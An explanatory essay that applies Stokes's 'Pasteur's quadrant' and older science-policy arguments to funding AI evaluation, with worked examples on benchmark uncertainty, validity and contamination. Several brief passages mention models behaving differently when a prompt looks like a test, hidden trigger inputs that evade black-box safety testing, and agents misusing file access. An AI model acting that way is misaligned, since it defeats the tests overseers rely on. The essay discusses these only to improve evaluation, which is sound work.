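# Pasteur's Quadrant and the Funding of AI Evaluation Research

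## AI tests, measurement science and Stokes's quadrants

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, run to inform a decision or a claim. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores now affect decisions well outside research. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds them in release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy debates.

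Measurement science is the general knowledge of what such tests measure, how uncertain their results are, and what those results predict beyond the tasks tested. This knowledge is still limited for AI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Much of the vocabulary for discussing whom to fund to produce more of this knowledge, and on what terms, comes from American science policy, chiefly from a 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush and a 1997 book by Donald Stokes, a professor of politics at Princeton.

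### What a score of 80% shows

Suppose a model answers 320 of a benchmark's 400 questions correctly, a score of 80%. A regulator, or a hospital considering buying the system, asks what the score implies about untested tasks. Running the test may have taken an afternoon, but answering that question requires knowledge about the test itself, which running it again will not provide.

An 80% score on a 400-question benchmark can be used to estimate two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. For generalized accuracy, the 400 questions are a sample, and the simplest estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores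 divided by the square root of the number of questions. With right-or-wrong scores averaging 80%, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 84%. If the regulator cares only about these 400 questions, that interval is too wide, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty and only the model's inconsistency between runs remains. One model can therefore be significantly better than another on the benchmark without being significantly better on the wider population of questions.

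The same average score can also reflect different patterns of error. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks: word problems about small tables of data, and judgments on whether an argument is logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table problems, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic problems. A buyer could plan around the first pattern by not using the model for the questions it fails. The second is harder to plan around because the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

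The interval of 76% to 84% applies only to further questions of the same kind, though. The 400 questions were not a random sample of the work of a hospital ward, so the interval does not cover performance there. Predicting that performance from the score takes two more pieces of knowledge, which are easy to confuse.

Construct validity is how far a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Intelligence testing has the same difficulty. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares models to test takers and benchmark questions to test items, and says that inferring an underlying trait from a score is valid only under conditions that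 someone has to state and check.

Researchers can check some of those conditions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. But safety benchmarks for the same concept frequently agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same one. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do, yet developers often report it as their only bias result when they release a commercial model. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since two teams may have had different and equally defensible ideas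 of "bias". But a buyer then needs to know which idea the score reflects, and often can't find out. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half relied on a contested definition of the concept or had no definition at all.

The other piece is predictive validity, which is how far a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. A benchmark might measure medical reasoning very well and still predict little about performance on a ward where notes are incomplete and staff phrase requests badly. It might also predict well for reasons its designers have misdescribed. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks for frontier AI. Princeton University researchers who put 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs told NIST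 that their findings fit a growing body of field reports of a gap between AI agents' scores and their behaviour in deployment. The researchers call these findings, which come from a limited set of benchmarks, preliminary. Keller, Steed and Bergman still list as an open question how well tests before release predict behaviour after it.

A laboratory can run thousands of evaluations and add little to measurement science. Weidinger and colleagues say a science also needs theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise, and repeated refinement of both.

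### The linear model and Stokes's two questions

In July 1945 Bush, who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which oversaw American war research, sent the president *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a plan for science in peacetime. It described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends" that produces general knowledge. In Bush's account, applied research then uses that knowledge to give complete answers to particular problems, which makes basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". He also wanted to protect basic research from demands for quick results.

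Readers usually take the linear model from these passages. In this model, basic research comes first and flows one way into applied research, development and use. The idea is older than the report. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology against the whole basic/applied distinction, traces it to a long-standing habit of ranking the work of the head above the work of the hand. For AI tests, the linear model would mean that theorists first work out what a finite test can reveal about a system, and evaluators later use their results.

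Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, objected that much of science has not proceeded from basic research to application. His favourite example was Louis Pasteur, who founded a branch of biology while working on spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. In *Completing the Bush Model*, a shorter account of the argument, Stokes asked where Pasteur belongs on a line running from basic to applied research. Pasteur cared fully about both understanding and use, so he would have to be at both ends at once, not in the middle. Stokes therefore folded the line at its midpoint to a right angle, making two scales. One measures how far research seeks fundamental understanding, and the other how far considerations of use inspire it. Stokes acknowledged that both are matters of degree, but treating them as yes-or-no questions gives four cells.

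Pure basic research seeks understanding with no use in view. Stokes named its quadrant after Niels Bohr, who sought a model of the atom. Pure applied research, Thomas Edison's quadrant, seeks a usable result but not general understanding. Use-inspired basic research, Pasteur's quadrant, seeks general understanding of a problem that the researcher chose because it matters in practice.

Stokes left the fourth cell unnamed but insisted that it was not empty. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, reprints Stokes's description of what belongs there: systematic study of particular things, aimed at neither general explanation nor application. Stokes's example was the painstaking record of markings and species behind Peterson's field guide to North American birds. Others have since proposed names. In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a talk at a 2026 physics meeting,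 Tsao suggested Enrico Fermi, for work that turns existing knowledge into something people want, such as nuclear physics into a bomb. But such work has a use in view, so by Stokes's two questions it would not belong in the unnamed cell.

### Four evaluation projects

Four projects, all of them about AI tests, show how differently the cells can fill.

| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
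| **Seeks understanding** | Bohr: a theorem on what finite samples can reveal | Pasteur: a study of why a safety test failed to predict deployment |
| **Does not seek understanding** | Unnamed: a routine score run | Edison: a pre-release safety test |

The pre-release safety test is the easiest to place, and it belongs in Edison's quadrant. A team may have two weeks before launch to check whether a model will help a user break into a computer network. If it will, the developer adds a safeguard or delays the launch, and the team moves on to the next model. The work may be careful and very valuable, but it stops once the developer has decided what to do. Stokes describes how Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an effect that bore on the discovery of the electron, wrote it in a notebook and went back to making lamps. Testers under a deadline will likewise pass over oddities such as a model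 that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test.

Now suppose the model passed and users ran into the bad behaviour anyway. The test prompts may have been too tidy, the model may have recognised the test, or users may have asked for things the designers had not imagined. A study of why the test failed would belong in Pasteur's cell, because the developer needs the answer for its next release and a good answer would also apply to other models and tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is a closely related published study, although it concerns forecasting in general rather than explaining one failure. Its researchers simulated the use of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models before launch and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates observed afterwards, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025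 and March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4, they made the predictions without seeing the outcomes. They also examined whether models suspect a test less often in a simulated deployment than in a handwritten test. The comparison left out business accounts, API traffic and the coding agent Codex, so it is more relevant to ordinary chat than to hospital uses.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a theorem about two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other is not. If triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs, the chance of missing all of them in *m* independent tries is (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*m*ε). To push that chance below η, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tries. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of missing it, that is about 30,000 tries.

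Worse, the triggers may be more common in use than in testing. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly on dry roads and sold to someone who lives where it snows. Let δ be the share of triggers in deployment, ε their share in testing, and *L* the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and the rest. Srivastava proves that every method of estimating deployment risk from *m* random test inputs has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*. If δ is one in five, *L* is 1, ε is one in 10,000 and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points, in a case where the true risk could be either zero or 20%. Better statistical methods cannot remove that error, but more tests can shrink it, as can information from outside the test, such as monitoring after release or a look at the model's internals.

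This theorem would belong in Bohr's cell if a mathematician had proved it out of curiosity about sampling. Srivastava opens with the safety testing of deployed systems, which puts the paper closer to Pasteur's. The same theorem can sit in either cell because Stokes classifies research by the researcher's motives. *RIP* treats this as a serious weakness of the scheme, since motives at the time of the work reveal little about where the results end up. It is at least a nuisance for funders, because an application form shows a stated motive, which anyone can write.

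The routine score run is the most modest of the four. Someone tests a new model on the usual benchmarks because results tables usually have those columns. Strictly speaking, this is hardly an evaluation, since no decision depends on the outcome. If a buyer relies on the score, the run becomes applied work. Such records can also contribute to scientific understanding later, much as a bird guide can help a biologist. Desai and colleagues, for example, checked some of their rankings against results that HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, had collected.

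### Three ways to spend the money

A funder who wants better AI tests can pay for testing alone. The money buys staff, computing time and access to models, and the testing produces results about named systems. NIST's programme for testing models on blind data, which developers have not seen, would be an example if it funded only the scoring. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme's purpose as standardised, independent evaluation.

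The funder can instead pay for use-inspired basic research tied to testing. Evaluators still work on real systems, but the funding also covers the repeated runs, deployment records and comparisons of forecasts with outcomes that they need to produce findings about the tests themselves.

The third choice is separately funded theory. A funder pays for theoretical work on evaluation and judges it independently of any testing programme, so the theorist doesn't have to produce test results. This work need not fall in Bohr's quadrant, because only its budget and referees are separate. A separate funder may well support someone like Srivastava, whose theorems start from a practical worry.

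Testing that seeks no general understanding belongs in Edison's quadrant, however urgent the problem or important the system. People easily mistake it for use-inspired basic research, because both start from the same problem and may involve the same team working on the same models. When Weidinger and colleagues ask the field to move towards "use-inspired basic research", they mean scientific understanding of the properties that matter in deployment. A funder could adopt the phrase, pay for a larger batch of more realistic tests, and get useful results without that understanding. Klahr complains of another misreading of Stokes, in which education researchers habitually treat Pasteur's quadrant as the only worthwhile one, although Stokes ranked none of the quadrants above the others.

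Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a programme does research or only testing. Carnegie Mellon University and NIST run a joint centre, *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*, which promises to integrate research and application. Its core phases include defining a project's goals, testing the model on existing data, attacking it to find weaknesses, and trying it in the field. These could be steps in testing one system for one client, or they could contribute to general findings, depending on what the centre does with the results. A rough check is to ask what will still be useful once the developer has retired the model. If the money also funded research, the results should help with the next system as well as record how the old one scored.

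Pasteur's example does not support funding tests alone. If a testing programme produces no general knowledge, that is not by itself evidence against Stokes's argument.

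## The case for funding theory separately

The case for a separate theory budget is much older than AI evaluation. Its main arguments come from a government committee in 1945, an economist writing in 1959 and a physical chemist writing in 1962. Each gives a different reason why a funder who wants general knowledge should not expect it as a by-product of practical work.

### Pressure on a shared budget

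Stokes credits Bush with "a kind of Gresham's Law" in which applied research drives out pure research when the two are mixed, as bad money drives good money out of circulation. The wording comes from an appendix to Bush's report, written by a committee under Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University. The committee wrote that under pressure for immediate results, "applied research invariably drives out pure" unless deliberate policies prevent it. It concluded that pure research needs special protection and assured support.

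"Invariably" is a strong word, but ordinary scheduling decisions can displace research. A team of ten might test AI models before release, with a launch every two months, while two of its members study why last year's scores failed to predict behaviour in use. When a launch runs late, the manager moves those two onto the tests for a fortnight, and does so again at the next launch. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave the team without a finished study at the end of the year.

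As evidence, the committee noted that before the war the United States spent about $40 million a year on pure research and $227 million on applied research. During the 1930s industrial research doubled and government research tripled, while university research grew by half and the endowed research institutes shrank by nearly 15%. These figures show that applied research grew faster, which is a weaker claim than the committee's law. University research was still growing, and the Depression alone could have cut the institutes' income. Most of the money also came from separate budgets, so the totals show little about what happens when pure and applied research share one. The committee's remarks on the war are more relevant. It called much of science's wartime success "unhealthy" because the government had achieved it by disrupting or displacing basic work. An evaluation team with a launch date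 is in a position closer to that of the wartime laboratories.

The same appendix is hard to apply to measurement because the committee put the setting of standards, such as those for hormones, drugs and X-ray therapy, in a third category called background research. The committee thought that large teams could carry out such work to a plan, because its aims and methods are reasonably clear in advance, and named the Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, as an excellent example. By that reasoning, measurement science for AI belongs in a planned federal programme, with no special protection for theorists, only where its aims and methods are already clear. They are fairly clear for computing the standard error of a benchmark score, but much less so for predicting what an AI agent will do on a hospital ward.

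### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In January 1945 the panel of the BBC's *Brains Trust*, which included Bertrand Russell and the chemist Michael Polanyi, was asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither man could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. Within months there was one, the atomic bomb. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) used the story to argue that planners cannot steer research towards public benefit, and he wrote of science in general: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind, since physicists still had to make a dozen or more major discoveries before anyone could build one.

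Polanyi's alternative rests on an analogy with a very large jigsaw puzzle. If an organiser shares out the pieces and sends the helpers to separate rooms, few of the pieces in any one room will fit together. If a single director decides every move, the group can do no better than the director. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so each can respond as soon as another fits a piece. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate this way through publication, and that funders should therefore follow scientific opinion and back the most promising people and subjects. Scientists would still judge each other's work for plausibility, scientific value and originality.

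Polanyi described an attempt by the Royal Society, in 1945 and 1946, to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Its chemistry committee recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but the recommendation never reached Polanyi, although he was Professor of Physical Chemistry at Manchester. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices, but one half-hearted exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

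The argument from relativity also needs adjusting for AI evaluation. Nobody knew what relativity would be used for, but a funder of AI evaluation already knows what the knowledge is for. The funder still can't know which branch of mathematics or statistics will supply it, and that is a fair reason to let theorists choose their own problems. The jigsaw analogy, though, is an argument against complete separation. AI developers keep many of their test results private, so a theorist with an independent grant and no access to those results is like someone working on the jigsaw in a separate room.

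### Nelson's argument, with numbers

Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, made the economic case in a 1959 article, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". He argued that a private funder pays the whole cost of basic research but captures only part of the benefit.

Suppose statisticians could work out, for $2 million, how many test questions developers need for a new kind of task. Ten developers would each save $500,000 by dropping redundant tests. The work is worth doing because it would save $5 million in total, but a developer who paid for it alone would spend $2 million to save $500,000. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $200,000 and come out $300,000 ahead. A developer who stayed out while the other nine paid would save the full $500,000. Each therefore has a reason to leave, and once only three remain, each would owe about $667,000, more than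 it would save, and would leave as well.

By contrast, a developer will probably buy a $300,000 pre-release safety test if it may prevent a $1 million recall. Rivals gain little from the result because it concerns only one model.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose only one such theoretical project in four succeeds, but a success would save $500,000 for each of forty organisations, including hospitals and insurers that nobody could have named beforehand. The expected benefit is still $5 million (a quarter of $20 million), but any one organisation can expect only $125,000 of it. Nelson saw that firms with many lines of business had the most reason to pay for basic research, because they were more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

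The researchers could try to recover the cost by selling licences to the result. But if a licence costs $600,000, a developer that would save $500,000 by using the result will not buy one, even though letting it use the result would cost nothing. Nelson therefore wanted basic results in the public domain. In a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he judged that most of the argument had held up, but corrected it to recognise that universities and firms can patent some basic results and have done so.

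This is a strong argument for public money and open publication but a weaker one for theory in particular. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that applied discoveries also spill over to firms that did not pay for them. If a well-made public benchmark cost $2 million and saved ten developers $500,000 each, the calculation would be the same. The chapter on the economics of research in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) emphasizes the guidance that open, exploratory research gives to private applied work, and a result on redundant tests is guidance of that kind. But public research can provide such guidance while aiming at practical problems. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book against government science funding, credits publicly funded research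 of this kind with enormous gains in American agriculture and much of the knowledge behind modern drugs.

### From the linear model to a budget rule

Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo wrote *In defence of the linear model* (2010) to separate the model from the caricature they thought its many critics were attacking. They accepted some criticisms and argued that a refined version of the model could absorb many others. For example, one can accept that practical problems often prompt basic research and still hold that later applications depend on the general knowledge that research produces.

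They also argued that the model is neutral on policy, and this point matters more to a funder. Someone who agrees that theory comes first could still leave it to universities, companies or the testing programme itself. The case for a separate budget needs a further premise. Nelson's argument supports public funding, and Polanyi's supports letting scientists choose their problems, but a single well-run programme could in principle do both. Only the Bowman committee's claim about pressure supports separation itself, and it has the least evidence of the three.

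Scientists have used that claim in recent budget debates. In 2020 members of Congress proposed spending up to $100 billion over five years on a new directorate for use-inspired research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose annual budget was then about $8.5 billion. Seven senior scientists, including a former director of the National Institutes of Health, welcomed the plan in *Should the Endless Frontier of Federal Science be Expanded?* (Baltimore, Conn et al., 2021), but they did not want basic research to get only the money the new directorate left over. The bill already barred new activities in that directorate unless Congress kept the older directorates' budgets level with inflation. The scientists wanted Congress to guarantee the older directorates increases above inflation before the new one could grow. A funder of AI evaluation could adopt the same rule and let the testing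 budget grow only in years when the theory budget does.

### What a proof can do that another test cannot

Running more tests quickly becomes impractical when the tasks are open-ended. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls this a curse of dimensionality because the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If an evaluator divides each feature of a task, such as its length or language, into ten levels, trying every combination once takes 1,000 tests for three features and ten billion for ten.

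Theory can sometimes show which conclusions a limited sample will support and which no finite sample will. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) does this for one common kind of evaluation, in which the evaluator has a model and a random sample of real documents and wants to know how closely the model matches the source of those documents, called the ground truth. A metric is a number for how far a model is from the ground truth, so lower is better.

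Their central definition concerns choosing between two models. A metric is strongly evaluable if some procedure, given enough real documents, will almost always pick the better model, or one that is worse by no more than a margin the evaluator can make as small as desired. The evaluator must be able to fix the number of documents in advance, and that number must be enough for any two models and any ground truth. A metric is weakly evaluable if the procedure can only keep the chosen model's distance from the truth within some fixed multiple of the other's. With a multiple of three, if the rejected model is 0.05 from the truth, the chosen one might be 0.15 away.

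Aiyer and colleagues then look at metrics built from a family of yes/no tests, such as "is this email longer than 200 words?" Each test has a gap between the share of real emails that pass and the share of the model's emails that pass, and the metric is the largest gap in the family. Whether an evaluator can measure it depends on how flexible the family is. Statisticians express this flexibility as the VC dimension, the largest number of items on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Tests of the form "longer than *t* words" have a VC dimension of one, because they can pass or fail any single email, but given two emails of different lengths, no such test passes the shorter and fails the longer.

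If the VC dimension is a finite number *d*, the metric is strongly evaluable. The number of documents needed is proportional to (*d* log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure, so halving ε requires a little over four times as many documents. If the VC dimension is infinite, for example because the family contains every possible yes/no test on an unlimited range of documents, the evaluator can still choose to within a factor of three. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a better factor. Part of this result comes from a general theorem on estimating probability distributions that Yatracos published in 1985.

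The most striking results are negative, such as the proof that no finite sample can rank models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This popular metric averages, over real documents, the logarithm of how much more probable each document truly is than the model makes it. The proof uses two models that differ only on two rare documents, A and B. The first model gives A a probability of one in a million and B a far smaller one, and the second model does the reverse. The true distribution is identical to one of the two models. An evaluator who collects 1,000 real documents has about a 99.9% chance of seeing neither A nor B, and then has to guess which model is correct. The correct model has a divergence of zero, but the other's can be arbitrarily large, because the smaller probability can be arbitrarily small. Collecting a billion documents doesn't solve the problem in general, since A and B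 may be rarer still.

The same difficulty affects perplexity, a standard score for language models based on the average log-probability that a model gives to real text. Aiyer and colleagues show that perplexity can misrank two models by total variation, the metric that uses every possible yes/no test, even though a different procedure would rank them to within a factor of three. An evaluator who cares about total variation should therefore change the scoring method rather than buy more data, because extra documents won't fix the old method. They also show that an obvious remedy, a metric that counts only how often a model badly underestimates a document's probability, fails without further assumptions.

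These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every pair of models and every ground truth, but an evaluator may still rank two particular models correctly. Perplexity does track total variation when one of the two models is already very close to the truth. The theorems also do not rule out comparing models by ordinary accuracy scores, since any single test with bounded results is strongly evaluable. However, the framework is a poor fit for safety testing. It assumes that the sample comes from the source that matters, and it covers how faithfully a model reproduces that source, not whether an agent will misuse its access to a company's files.

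The paper is nevertheless a fair example of what separately funded theory can produce. Its acknowledgements list the European Research Council, the Israel Science Foundation, university centres, a gift from Adobe and other research grants, but no AI testing programme. Two of the four researchers also work at Google, so private firms do pay for some of this work, as Nelson's argument allows. The problem also came partly from experiments. Before Aiyer and colleagues wrote, experimenters had already reported that models with good perplexity scores often do not perform well on later tasks.

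### Universal intelligence and universal psychometrics

Evaluators can learn from negative results what to avoid. Theorists have also tried to work out from first principles what a good test would measure, and two of those attempts are old enough that we can check whether testers used them.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent as its ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and turned the phrase into a formula:

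Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives rewards, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Much of the definition's appeal was that it covers any agent and doesn't refer to human skills.

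Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can compute *K*. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built an approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ (unrelated to the later DARPA programme with the same initials). They generated random short programs in a minimal programming language and used them as environments to test several learning algorithms. The rankings were largely what researchers would have expected. But program length depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can change scores so drastically that the measure is subjective.

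Testers did not adopt the definition, and developers don't report universal-intelligence scores when they release a model. It had more influence as an idea than as a way to measure systems, much like axiomatic measurement theory in psychology. François Chollet discussed it at length in 2019 when he introduced the ARC puzzles, which many developers now use. He also offered his own formula for how efficiently a system acquires new skills, but ARC scores are just the share of puzzles solved.

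José Hernández-Orallo took a more practical route. In 2010 he and David Dowe proposed a test that would adjust its difficulty to the subject's performance and that an examiner could stop at any time. When his group gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, the two scored about the same, which counted against the test because people are far more capable. In 2014 he and his colleagues set out universal psychometrics, which dropped the single score and aimed to measure particular abilities in any person, animal or machine by relating performance to task difficulty.

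Burden, who builds on Hernández-Orallo's definitions, illustrates the idea with mazes. Suppose a system reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide and fails on larger ones. It scores 80% on a test with 80 small mazes and 20 large ones, and 20% when the proportions are reversed. The description "solves mazes up to 20 squares wide" is true in both cases and, unlike a percentage alone, can be used to predict the score on a test with a different mixture.

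Some researchers have taken up this second theory, at first mostly those close to Hernández-Orallo. Burden still judged in 2024 that the prevailing methods of AI evaluation were fundamentally inadequate, and wrote that the alternative is harder partly because it requires a detailed understanding of the ability in question and of how difficulty affects performance. The width of a maze is easy to measure, but a request for legal advice has no such obvious scale of difficulty, so someone has to construct one, check it on many systems and revise it as systems improve. A grant for theory alone may not cover that work, and a team testing for a launch would rarely have time for it.

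## The case for use-inspired basic research

A difficulty scale for legal requests requires both theory and testing, and Stokes thought that much good science combines the two. He thought American policy had trouble recognising this because Bush's report claimed that basic research has no practical ends in view and that it sets the pace of technological progress. Stokes called these claims canons and answered both with historical cases.

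### Machines that came before their science

Basic research does not always come before invention. James Watt built his steam engine before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics, and Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013), in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle*, the longer paper behind the essay *RIP*, add that thermodynamics owes a great deal to the engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get out of a given amount of heat. This practical question led to a law that applies to every heat engine. In its modern form, the law says that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c the temperature at which the engine gives up its waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 20°C (293 K), the limit is about 21%,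 however well the engine is built.

Stokes also cited scientists who explained phenomena then known only in technology. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of the electronic components that General Electric was making, which were of a kind nobody had seen before the components existed. His account of their physics won a Nobel Prize and gave the company patents that protected its market for years.

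Another of these cases produced a measurement standard. Klaus von Klitzing was studying the voltage across a very thin conducting layer, of the kind found in refined transistors, at low temperatures and in strong magnetic fields. He found that the voltage rose in exact steps, which theory had predicted only approximately. As Narayanamurti and colleagues recount, the steps were so precise that scientists used them to define electrical resistance. AI models also produce phenomena that nobody could have studied before the models existed, such as acting differently when a prompt looks like a test.

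Such cases show that science can follow technology, but because they were selected, they cannot show how often it does. In other cases, technology followed science. *Discovery is not the opposite of application* (Peiris, 2026) describes how British funders paid for gravitational-wave research for more than four decades before the first detection in 2015. The Glasgow group's methods for suspending the detectors' mirrors later went into a small gravity sensor that now monitors volcanoes, and other vibration techniques from the project help turn stem cells into bone. The research began with a purely scientific question and the uses came later, much as Bush would have predicted. But Peiris, a cosmologist defending curiosity-driven budgets, also stresses that the same people and the same funding stream produced both the discovery and its applications.

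### Pasteur's two aims

Stokes used Pasteur to answer the other canon. Pasteur began as a crystallographer, studying racemic acid with no practical aim. He then worked on making production more reliable for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar. He found that living microbes carried out fermentation, that different microbes gave different products, and that some could live without air. If a particular organism could spoil a vat, another might cause a disease. The general knowledge he had gained from a practical problem thus led him back to practice, in his work on diseases of silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, and rabies. According to the Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, his first engineered vaccine came from a botched experiment in what was then a purely scientific project on livestock disease.

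Stokes concluded that the desire to understand and the desire to be useful are independent. He gave the example of Keynes, who wanted to understand economies at a fundamental level in order to relieve the misery of depression. Stokes also claimed that every basic discipline owes its modern form partly to use-inspired research, but a handful of examples can't support a claim that broad.

The independence of the two aims answers the claim that they conflict by nature, but not the Bowman committee's claim about pressure, because compatible aims can still compete for a researcher's time. Pasteur and Langmuir had unusual freedom to follow a practical problem wherever it led.

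In a related objection, The Roots of Progress argues that a project aims at either discovery or invention at any given moment, and that the great laboratories were good at switching quickly between them. Pasteur's work on fermentation began as process improvement and turned into microbiology. On this reading, Stokes's quadrant describes a whole career or programme better than a single experiment. The objection matters less for a three-year grant, which can include many switches if its terms allow them.

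Stokes's proposals for funding were fairly general. He wanted funders to combine rigorous judgements of scientific promise with authoritative judgements of social need, which in a democracy have to come from elected government. He thought this would take new institutions but did not specify them in his essay. He also wanted scientists to stop promising that pure research would meet every technological need, because a public that believed the promise would eventually notice the unmet needs and withdraw its support.

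A funder of AI evaluation could put Stokes's proposal into practice with two panels. Regulators and hospitals would score each application from 1 to 5 for need, and statisticians and computer scientists would score it from 1 to 5 for scientific promise. A larger batch of routine safety tests might get 5 for need and 1 for promise, while an elegant theorem with no evident bearing on any test might get 1 and 5. A study of why a test of discharge summaries failed to predict errors on the ward might get 4 on both. The first panel alone would choose the batch and the second alone would choose the theorem, but adding the scores would favor the study.

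### From a misleading score to a general concept

Pasteur's path suggests how a testing problem might become a foundational question. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 85% of a 400-task programming benchmark, and a company that buys the model finds that it solves about 55% of similar tasks in its own files. The benchmark has misled the buyer. Very often the people who run the test never learn of the gap, because the buyer blames its own setup, keeps its records private, or has no one to report them to. For them to learn of it, somebody has to collect results after purchase and send them on.

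Suppose an evaluator sorts the tasks by date and finds that the model solved 285 of the 300 published before the developer collected its training data, but only 55 of the 100 published afterwards. The model may have seen the older tasks, or their solutions, in training. The quickest fix is to drop the 300 old tasks and report 55%, and a team with a launch next week would be right to do that. Someone still has to ask why the scores differ, but finding out takes time that a manager will not get back.

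Medicine offers some evidence that protected time helps. Anckaert, Cassiman and Cassiman (2020), in *Fostering practice-oriented and use-inspired science in biomedical research*, studied doctors who also do research and found that partial release from clinical duties increased their engagement in basic research. Their basic research was also more likely to draw on earlier applied work and to lead to applied and industrial follow-up. An evaluator released from launch work for two days a week would be in a similar position, although testing AI models differs from treating patients.

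With that time, the evaluator can look for a general concept behind the one bad score. Let *c* be the share of tasks that the model saw in training, *r* its success rate on those, and *a* its success rate on tasks it has not seen. The reported score is then

*S* = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*a*

In the example, *S* is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85. The buyer wants to know *a*, but the benchmark gives *S*, and another model could get the same 85% with no exposure. Teams easily miss this step because they have already fixed their own benchmark. The explanation then remains a note about one leak, when it could have become a theory, as W. S. Gosset's work on samples at the Guinness brewery led to the statistics of small samples.

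The concept may still be wrong or incomplete, because the newer tasks may be harder. The evaluator can check this with an older model whose training ended before any of the 400 tasks appeared. If that model solves 50% of the older group and 40% of the newer one, difficulty probably accounts for about 10 points of the 40-point gap between the groups and exposure for about 30, so the formula needs a term for difficulty. The concept should also predict results on other tests. For instance, models should do worse on new medical questions than on old ones of equal difficulty, and the gap should vanish on tests that developers have never published.

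*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues for this kind of work in general. It describes a field split between engineering that chases benchmark scores and idealised theory that often fails on modern systems. It proposes that researchers value an idea for the patterns it predicts in real models, and design experiments to look for those patterns. In evaluation, the main obstacle is getting access to the dates of the training data, older models that still run, and competitors' tests. If the patterns a concept predicts do not appear, that is a good reason to stop pursuing it.

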